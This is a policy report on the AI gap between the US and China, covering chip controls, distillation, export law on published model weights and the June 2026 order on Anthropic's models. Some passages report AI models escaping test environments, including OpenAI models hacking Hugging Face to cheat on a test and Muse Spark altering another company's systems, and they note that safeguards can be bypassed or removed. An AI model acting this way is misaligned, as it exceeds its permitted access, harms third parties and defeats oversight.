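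Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 showed how quickly public rankings can change opinions. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a ranking of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up" (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). A week after the release, American and British government testers scored K3 at 32.2 percent overall for cyberattack ability, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall and probably six. On Raschka's measure, it was 95 days behind when Moonshot published the weights.

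### The trend since 2022

Chinese developers were already behind American ones when the AI chip controls began in October 2022. That August, Zhipu and Tsinghua University published GLM-130B and reported that it outperformed GPT-3, then more than two years old, on several tests. But Meta, which had no trouble buying chips, had published its own equivalent of GPT-3 only three months before GLM-130B. Few companies anywhere were hurrying to build such models before ChatGPT, so the two-year lag in 2022 is weak evidence of how chip shortages later affected Chinese developers.

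By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the lag varied between 4 and 14 months. More recent measurements disagree about the direction:

- On short hacking tasks, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to five months in 2026.
- On a general index, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by an average of three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI put the figure at four months in May 2026.
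- yaroslavvb's lag was widest, at nearly ten months, for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024. The comparison of 17 benchmarks finds its smallest gap a month later, when DeepSeek released R1.
- CAISI estimated that American models usually lead by about eight months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported its evaluation of V4 Pro as evidence that Chinese developers were losing ground.

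A single strong release can move estimates of the lag by several months. The lag was clearly longer for part of 2023 and 2024 than it is now, but nobody has shown a steady rise or fall since early 2025.

The difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant, because the leading models now improve faster. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its general index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step. A developer six months behind is therefore 7 points short, up from 3 at the older rate. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, may have had this in mind when he told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that the gap might "actually" be widening, as quoted by GovCon Wire. His company had just gone public, so he had little reason to exaggerate its weakness.

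### Models that American developers hold back

A lag measured from public releases starts when an American developer releases a model, which may be months after the developer finished it. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company releases an equally good one in July, as soon as it is ready. The public lag is three months, but the Chinese company finished its model six months after the American company did.

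Raschka acknowledges that American developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Mythos Preview. That model scored 80 percent on PortBench, while Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sold to the public, scored 61 percent. Axios's *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that some American developers were slowing their releases over security risks while Chinese developers pressed ahead. This shortens the lag between publicly released American and Chinese models even if Chinese research is no faster.

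Chinese developers also hold models back. Zhipu, for example, at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. But Chinese developers have less reason to wait than American ones, since a model that trails the leaders attracts customers only while it is new. Because their delays are shorter, the lag between public releases understates how far behind they are.

### Distillation

Distillation reduces the compute a Chinese developer needs and shortens its lag behind American developers. The developer sends an American model many questions and tasks, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This lets it skip many of the failed experiments that went into the original. But it can't start until the American model is available, so a developer that relies on distillation tends to stay a few months behind.

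Anthropic published the most detailed allegations in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Outsiders can't check how Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies, and Anthropic competes with all three.

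If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the text on which Zhipu trained GLM-5. That much distilled text can't replace a model's initial training, but it can matter much more in the later stages, when a model learns from far fewer examples how to write code or carry out a long task. DeepSeek's alleged share is too small to explain much of the company's progress.

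The White House's allegation against Kimi K3 has some indirect support. The Decoder links the claim to K3's weak results on cyberattacks. Copying could explain those results because Anthropic's public models refuse many hacking requests, so a developer who copies their answers gets few examples of hacking. Mowshowitz also thought K3 was "somewhat distilled" and probably better on benchmarks than in practice. Neither observation proves the allegation, and Moonshot may simply have put less work into cybersecurity.

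American developers defend against distillation by looking for accounts with unusual patterns of use, and some show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, which gives anyone copying the model less to learn from. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services, wherever they are based. The Trump administration announced a crackdown on distillation in April 2026, within a day of reports that Beijing planned to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*.

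The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips and Tokens* (November 2026) treats defenses against distillation and the chip rules as a combined threat. The two reinforce each other, because a developer with few chips gains the most from distillation, and one that can't distill needs more chips for its own experiments. But Chinese developers can keep using answers they have already collected and can buy access through middlemen, so a crackdown on distillation would take months to affect their models.

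### Prices

Chinese models usually cost less than the best American ones, but the difference depends on the comparison. The table gives developers' prices in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.74 | 3.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.40 | 4.40 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.75 | 4.50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 |

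The price per token is only part of the cost, because some models use many more tokens than others to do the same work. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI spent $15.17 per task on Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 on GLM-5.2. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28.

CAISI found a much smaller cost advantage when it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and newer American model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more. The British comparison used older flagship models, whose prices reflect their value when they were the best available. A customer who needs only that level of ability can now buy a small American model instead.

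Moonshot has raised its prices as its models have improved. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. At $2.11 per task, it is still about 2.8 times cheaper than Opus 5.5, but it is slower and gives longer answers, 송 (2026) reported for the South Korean news site Wikitree.

### Customers, revenue and capacity

Low prices have won Chinese developers customers abroad. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can switch between models, Chinese open-weight models rose from about 1 percent of usage in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, because large companies often buy directly from developers. Its figures also measure tokens rather than spending, which gives cheap models a larger share. MiniMax earned more than 70 percent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, but its total revenue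 was only about $53 million.

Zhipu's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and has doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI. Investors expect Zhipu to grow much larger. Its market value rose from $7 billion in January to $65 billion in July, while it was on the Entity List.

Revenue affects the gap because it pays for the next model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the contest between open and closed models will depend more on economics than on ability. It predicts that open models will win a growing share of repetitive, automated work, while closed developers could pull ahead by training on feedback from their many users. A Chinese developer that is only three months behind on a benchmark can therefore still lack the income to keep the gap from widening.

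Chinese developers have also turned away paying customers because they didn't have enough chips. Zhipu cut sales of its coding plan, raised its prices in February and March 2026, and refunded some subscribers in April. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Moonshot repeatedly restricted access to Kimi, and that ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant over the Spring Festival holiday to save chips. DeepSeek had an outage of nearly 12 hours in late March. Fortune (2024) described Chinese companies rationing their AI services two years earlier.

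Some of this rationing comes from high demand. New AI agents can use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task as a chatbot, and American developers ration their services too. But a company that could buy chips freely would buy more to serve its waiting customers. The chip shortage therefore reduces Chinese developers' income as well as their computing power, and benchmark scores don't measure the lost income.

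### Whether a steady gap supports either view

Supporters of the controls can point out that a constant shortage of compute should produce a constant delay. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which implies a lag of 6 to 11 months by the rough calculation given earlier. Private test results fit that range. Critics can reply that followers in any industry stay a few months behind by copying the leader. They can add that Chinese developers have kept up even though China received about 10 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 and the United States received 72 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*.

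American companies that trail the leaders give some idea of how far behind Chinese developers would be without the controls, which cannot be observed directly. In April 2026 Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's general index, slightly less than Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out the same month and scored 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. If Moonshot would have done as well as Meta with the same access to chips, the controls account for at most three months of its five-month lag.

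Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on Raschka's measure when Amazon published its weights on December 1, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3. If Amazon is a better comparison than Meta, the controls may account for none of Kimi K3's lag. Neither company is a close match for Moonshot. Meta can spend far more money, and Amazon has less need for a leading model of its own because it also sells Anthropic's.

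The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, which corresponds to a lag of more than eight months at the bottom of the range and none at the top. Some of the uncertainty probably affects every model's score in the same way, so the lag is less uncertain than this range implies, but a change of a month or two would still be too small to detect.

The remote-access rule and the defenses against distillation would have to widen the gap by much more than that before anyone could detect their effect. Anthropic forecasts a 12- to 24-month lead under tighter restrictions, which is large enough to test if testers use the same private benchmarks throughout.

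The lag isn't the only measure of success for BIS, which wants to keep dangerous abilities away from foreign militaries. GLM-5.3 is several months behind the leading models but already has such abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that it had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions of it, at a cost of about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

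## Published weights, in law and in the market

Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download the weights of their main models. US export rules generally don't apply to public information, so a developer can take a model outside those rules by posting its weights online. Publishing also reduces the effects of a chip shortage, because other companies supply the computing power to run the model.

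### The published-information rule

US export rules cover software and technology as well as goods, but they exempt unclassified material that has been made public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). Posting the material on an open website, placing it in a public library or handing it out at an open conference is enough. Authors may also send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors and journal editors if they intend it to become public on acceptance.

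An Entity List entry restricts only items covered by the export rules, and published software isn't covered. The Linux Foundation (2019), which runs many open-source projects, explained this a week after BIS listed Huawei, a member of the foundation. Huawei could keep downloading the foundation's public code. For the same reason, a listed Chinese developer may download the published weights of an American model.

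Whether a model counts as published can depend on its license terms, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). That clause limits who may sell access to the model but not who may pass on copies, so K3 probably still counts as published. A model probably wouldn't count as published if its license barred users from sharing the files.

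BIS has excluded some published material from the exception. Files posted online that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun stay under the export rules, as does published encryption software unless it meets certain conditions. Weights resemble the gun files in that a machine can use them directly, while a person learns almost nothing from reading them. BIS could write a similar exclusion for published weights.

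### The 2025 control on closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created its first control specifically for model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), explains why BIS chose weights over other parts of a model. A model's design is often public or fairly easy to work out, but producing new weights requires an expensive training run. A thief can also copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly.

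The rule required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with exceptions for companies from close allies. It put no new limits on using those models over a network. BIS wanted to control where the weights were stored, and expected foreign customers to keep using the models remotely.

A model counted as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is about 15 times as many operations as GLM-5's initial training took. Reaching the threshold on H100 chips running at 40 percent of peak speed would take about 70 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips.

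BIS exempted published weights regardless of how much compute was used to train them, and described this as consistent with its general practice. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published model, because a foreign buyer who was denied one could download something better. Developers could make this comparison themselves, relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, according to the National Law Review. They could also ask BIS to classify the model.

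Because of this second exemption, every improvement in open models, including Chinese ones, would have narrowed the American control. If the rule were in force in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro would set the level, and which models needed a license would depend on the test used. By Raschka's measure, an American model matched Kimi around September 1, so the control would mostly cover models released in the past three months. If Kimi is instead eight months behind, as CAISI usually finds for Chinese models, the control would also cover models from the spring.

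Foreign developers that trained closed models on controlled American hardware could also escape the rule by publishing, which is the side effect CSIS identified.

### After the repeal

BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and in November 2026 it formally repealed most of it, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster. The control's effectiveness was therefore never tested.

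The repeal doesn't change the treatment of published weights, because the general exception for published information is older than the Diffusion Rule and remains in force. Closed weights no longer have their own classification, but they are still technology under the export rules. A company would need a license to send them to a listed developer such as Zhipu. It could apparently send them to an unlisted Chinese company without one, unless another classification or a restriction on the buyer's activities applied. Few leading American developers are likely to do so, because they guard their weights closely for commercial reasons.

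BIS can still act against a single company. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a power to require a license for particular transactions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Neither power depends on the repealed classification. BIS could try to use them against an American developer that was about to publish a dangerous model, since the weights remain under the export rules until the developer posts them. Such an order would raise a free-speech question because it would stop the developer from publishing.

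### Bernstein and the question of free speech

The best-known case on this question also concerned export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had developed an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The government told him he needed a license because it treated strong encryption as a weapon, and Bernstein sued.

In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one in his favor. The majority reasoned that source code can be speech, even though a computer can run it, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. The license requirement was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that people had to get official permission before they could speak. The Constitution allows this only with strict safeguards, but the encryption rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set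 no deadline once a case went to the President, and did not let a court review a refusal.

*Bernstein v. United States* is weaker support for publishing weights than people often assume. The panel limited its ruling to source code and said that not all software is expressive. The opinion is also not binding precedent, because the full court withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case. The government loosened its encryption rules before the court could decide.

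The reasoning also applies poorly to weights. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that people use source code to exchange ideas, whereas weights serve only as instructions for a machine. Even the developer can't understand a trillion numbers by reading them. But researchers download weights to study how models work, and a court might protect publication for that purpose more readily than for commercial use.

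Another Lawfare essay takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are a form of "pure speech" because they model human expression, and that any rule on them has to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. It accepts that this is contestable and that lawmakers could still regulate AI systems. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written by legal scholars who disagreed about the merits of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, calls the free-speech case against the bill "quite weak".

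*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. Going by the 1999 opinion, these protections might be narrow grounds for refusal, firm deadlines and review by a court. The present export system would do badly on all three. BIS's 90-day clock can stop, a case can still go to the President, and the 2018 Act exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review. If a court ruled that weights are speech, BIS would struggle to defend requiring a license to publish them.

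### The exemption from government review

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review of advanced models. According to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), the review apparently excludes open-weight models, including American ones from Meta and the start-up Reflection AI. The exemption is hard to confirm because the government hadn't published the framework by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers among the unknowns.

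MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. They were responding to officials' suggestions that the government would put export controls on Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks developers should have to reduce a model's risks whether or not they publish its weights.

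MacCarthy's main example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on August 5, about four weeks after it had opened the model to developers. It plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would apparently exempt that version from the review. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should excuse the newer model from the same testing. He adds that Kimi K3, an open model, also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

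Users can remove an open model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes, which is a reason to test the model with its safeguards already removed. The test has to happen before publication, since the developer can't withdraw the model afterward if the results are bad. A common objection is that reviewing the safeguards is pointless if users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that users can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them. However, a closed model's developer can watch for this and suspend the account, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

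The exemption could also affect release pace. If the review delays closed models but not open ones, a developer that already meant to publish its weights gains a small advantage over its closed rivals. A developer in a hurry also has some reason to publish, though few would give away a leading model to save a few weeks.

### Why a developer short of chips publishes

A developer that publishes a model no longer has to supply all the computing power its users need. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for every token it processes, while training takes about six. A model has therefore used as much compute in service as in its initial training once

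tokens served = 3 × tokens used in training

Zhipu trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, so serving the model would take as much computation as training it after about 85 trillion tokens. At a trillion tokens a day, users would reach that total in less than three months. Chips tend to run less efficiently when serving users than during training, so serving would overtake training in chip-hours even sooner.

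Most of a successful model's lifetime compute can thus go into serving it, which anyone with suitable chips can do. An American cloud company can run GLM-5 on Nvidia chips that nobody may sell to Zhipu without a license. Customers get the model at full speed, and Zhipu can keep more of its own chips for research.

Publishing weights also removes obstacles for foreign users, who can run the models without opening an account with a Chinese company or sending it their data. Zixuan Li, a product director at Zhipu, told ChinaTalk in November 2025 that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our models". Usage has since grown quickly. By one count in Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models made up roughly 61 percent of OpenRouter usage among the top models in 2026.

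An incident in July 2026 showed why even American companies want such models. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main website for sharing open models, to cheat on the test. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu, which is on the Entity List. Running the model on its own hardware, Hugging Face worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, as Uren (2026) recounts in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

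Publication also protects a model from later restrictions. A government can make a company switch off a hosted service, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed, but it can't retrieve files from thousands of computers around the world. Schiffer (2026) concludes in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. That goes further than the evidence on published weights, because publication keeps an existing model in circulation but the developer still needs chips to train its successor.

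### What publishing does not replace

Publishing a model's weights doesn't give its developer more chips to train the next model. Zhipu can't use an American host's chips to train GLM-5.5 just because that host runs GLM-5. The chip rules therefore restrict an open developer's research as much as a closed developer's.

Publishing weights doesn't end a developer's shortage of serving capacity. Zhipu cut sales of its coding subscription in January 2026 even though anyone could already download its main models. Many customers evidently preferred to buy from Zhipu, perhaps because its subscription was cheap or because they didn't want to choose a hosting provider.

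Revenue is a harder problem, because other companies can sell access to a published model without paying the developer. Moonshot protects its income partly by selling each model before giving it away. It announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and published the weights 11 days later, and it waited 12 days with K3.1 Pro. Its license also requires the largest hosts to negotiate. Sharma reports that Moonshot's income from paid access has tripled since K3's release, so free weights evidently haven't stopped customers from paying. But a rise from a low base may still leave Moonshot earning far less than an American developer.

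Alibaba can afford to give its Qwen models away because they attract customers to Alibaba Cloud, whose AI revenue helps justify spending about $17 billion a year on new infrastructure. A start-up without a cloud business has to recover its training costs from the model itself.

Sharma thinks published weights also help sell Chinese hardware. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model that used a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. When DeepSeek released its latest model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their products the same day. The combination of Chinese models and Chinese chips could become a serious advantage if customers abroad came to rely on it, but so far it takes only days to adapt a Chinese model to American chips. Chinese chipmakers also have few chips to spare for export.

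A ministry abroad that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep it forever, but will want a better one within a year. Sharma argues that this need for the next release gives the supplier power over its users. It also lets chip controls affect a market full of free Chinese models. If a chip shortage delays the next Chinese model or makes it worse, customers abroad can switch to another developer's.

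### Using a listed developer's weights in the United States

Zhipu's place on the Entity List doesn't stop Americans from using its published models, modifying them, or selling products based on them. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) calls every dealing with a listed organization a "red flag" and advises companies to proceed with caution.

American companies have to take more care with anything they send back to a listed developer. Suppose a company fine-tunes GLM-5.2 to summarize medical records. It can use the new weights, sell them to a hospital, or post them online, where anyone, including Zhipu, can download them. But if it sends them to Zhipu privately, it is exporting unpublished technology to a listed company and probably needs a license. Showing unpublished source code to a Zhipu engineer visiting California may count as a deemed export.

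In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, and the later Homeland Security order does the same for civilian agencies. These orders apply even though DeepSeek isn't on the Entity List, while private companies can still use models from Zhipu, a listed company.

### Where controls can still work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The table below tests this argument on a Chinese open model, from training to private use.

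| Point | What Washington can restrict | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Chips and large amounts of rented compute | Smuggled, Chinese and licensed chips; smaller training runs |
| Decision to publish | Very little, since the developer and its weights are in China | Nearly everything |
| Download sites | American sites such as Hugging Face | Chinese sites; copies passed between users |
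| Hosting for customers | American cloud companies | Foreign hosts that already have chips |
| Private copies | Government agencies' and contractors' use | Nearly everyone else's use |

Washington has the least control in the second row. It could try to stop an American developer from publishing a model's weights, but only Beijing has that power over a Chinese model. Chip controls apply earlier and can affect which models are developed at all.

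Published weights are easy to download, but large models need expensive machines to run. Most businesses rent these machines, so they depend on a host that a government can regulate. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, which take up 744 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs at least ten H100s. GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, would need 38. Storing the parameters less precisely reduces these numbers but usually lowers quality somewhat.

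How useful this is depends on what the government is trying to prevent. If it wants to keep Chinese models from winning customers, it can still do a lot through American hosts after publication. If it wants to keep a dangerous ability from a foreign military, needing ten H100s to run the model is not much of an obstacle, because smugglers have brought in far more than that and Chinese chips can also run it. For that purpose, Khawam's warning about published weights is right, and the controls have to work before publication.

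R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks a similar question about closed models: whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily and who must look elsewhere. Making a capability harder to use can still have some value. Renting machines abroad involves more delay and expense for a criminal than using an ordinary account, though a state can absorb both.

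### Proposals to restrict Chinese open models

Kimi K3 led officials in Washington to consider restrictions in July 2026. The White House had accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List entries would be "on the table". The administration was also reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Seven senators urged the Commerce Department to examine these models, citing the program that removed Huawei equipment from American networks.

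These measures would affect published weights differently. An Entity List entry would restrict Moonshot's suppliers but leave Americans free to use K3. Full sanctions could stop a large American host from signing the agreement that K3's license requires, so they would hurt Moonshot more than a developer using the MIT license, which requires no agreement. Liability for hosts would affect models under either license, since American cloud companies would probably drop them to avoid lawsuits. A company could still run either kind of model on its own machines.

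A ban on downloading would be harder still. Sharma doubts it would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing. A Chinese company in China can't claim First Amendment rights, but Americans have some right to receive foreign publications. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver Communist propaganda mailed to them from abroad. Congress has exempted "informational materials" from the main sanctions law since 1988, and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked orders against TikTok. No court has decided whether the exemption covers weights.

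Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Many of them have a commercial interest in these models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and start-ups build products on them. Developers of closed models have a commercial interest in restrictions. Uren cites a source close to the administration who told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

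Some critics also question the grounds for a ban. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, a competitor of Moonshot, did not think distillation could account for K3's performance. If he is right, a crackdown on distillation would not stop Chinese developers from producing strong models, and a ban on using those models would punish American users for a practice that mattered less than officials believed.

The practical objection to a ban is that it would mostly restrict law-abiding users. The reporter Tony Peng, quoted by MacCarthy, says that legitimate American companies would lose access while bad actors abroad downloaded the files. MacCarthy answers that governments still ban guns and pirated films although some people get them anyway, and that a ban could reach the download sites and cloud companies most people use. The hardware needs of large models support MacCarthy's argument for ordinary users,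 who would often need a cloud company to run them, but not for foreign states that have their own hardware.

A ban would also take useful tools from defenders, as Hugging Face's experience shows. Stout wants a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. An article in Just Security warns that export controls on American open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access. It recommends judging each model separately.

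*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for all models, whatever their origin. A model that failed could not be sold or hosted in the United States. Such testing avoids treating a harmless Chinese model as a threat merely because it is Chinese, but it would work only if Chinese developers cared enough about the American market to submit their models before publishing them. MacCarthy thinks the prospect of access to that market would also encourage Beijing to cooperate on AI safety.

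Sharma objects that Washington is concentrating on the wrong thing. She expects lasting dependence to come from the chips, cloud services and training that Chinese companies sell alongside their model weights. Weights are much easier to replace than radio towers, though supporters of early restrictions could cite the removal of Chinese equipment from rural telecommunications networks as a reason to act before Chinese models become established. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion for that work, but the approved costs rose to $4.98 billion and it was still unfinished six years later. Sharma would rather have the United States offer good open models of its own, with affordable computing power.

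Beijing may restrict Chinese open models before Washington does. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese government was reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its developers' most advanced models. Uren thinks the government will grow uncomfortable with letting anyone download a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks, since users can easily remove the safeguards. Chinese controls would apply before the weights are published, which American controls can't do. Chinese developers would also lose the foreign users and computing power that publishing brings, so the chip shortage would constrain a developer like Zhipu more.

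## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

A developer can switch off a model within hours if the weights have never left its own or its partners' servers. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to switch off its two best models, and the public waited almost three weeks to get one of them back. The order is an unusually clear cause of delay, because the models were finished and already in use.

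### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organizations for defensive cybersecurity, through a program called Project Glasswing. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

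Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was an is-informed letter, a kind of private notice that BIS more often sends to chip suppliers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a license before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign national anywhere, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company switched off both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

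Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. It let approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

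### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An online service may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these proves citizenship. A user in Seattle, for example, may be a Japanese engineer who lives there. Even checking passports might not have been enough, because US export rules don't normally count green-card holders and refugees as foreign.

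Business customers pose a further problem because Anthropic may know which company holds an account but not who works there. Many companies also build Claude into products for users Anthropic never deals with.

Mistakes could also have led to severe penalties. The 2018 export control act allows a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for each willful violation. If 50 million foreigners had tried to use Fable 5, a check that stopped 99.9 percent of them would still have let 50,000 through.

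The June 26 letter approved whole organizations, including their foreign staff, so nobody had to check individuals. That works for a model with a few dozen or a few hundred institutional customers, but not for one open to the public. With more notice, Anthropic might have kept Fable 5 running for companies willing to verify their own employees. The Tech Policy Press article *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic’s Mythos but major questions remain* says the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Shutting down completely did make the order's drawbacks obvious to American customers, but Anthropic had little time to arrange anything narrower.

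### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick based the order on the risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. According to the Bloomberg report *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), he didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order's immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking.

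The concern was reasonable in principle. Anthropic says the underlying model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It also expects that someone will eventually find a general way around its safeguards. In February, Anthropic had accused Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access its models, so it could hardly argue that foreign governments would be unable to gain access.

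Anthropic replied that the reported bypass gave access to routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. When it tested other models on the same tasks, several less capable ones did just as well, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, keeping Fable 5 from China would not have denied China the ability described in the Amazon report. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other models had the same capability, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

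The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic handled the warning. Axios reports that the administration believes the company failed to respond seriously after Amazon raised its concerns. According to Reuters, the administration contacted the company on Friday, the day it sent the letter. Unless there were earlier contacts, Anthropic had at most a few hours to respond.

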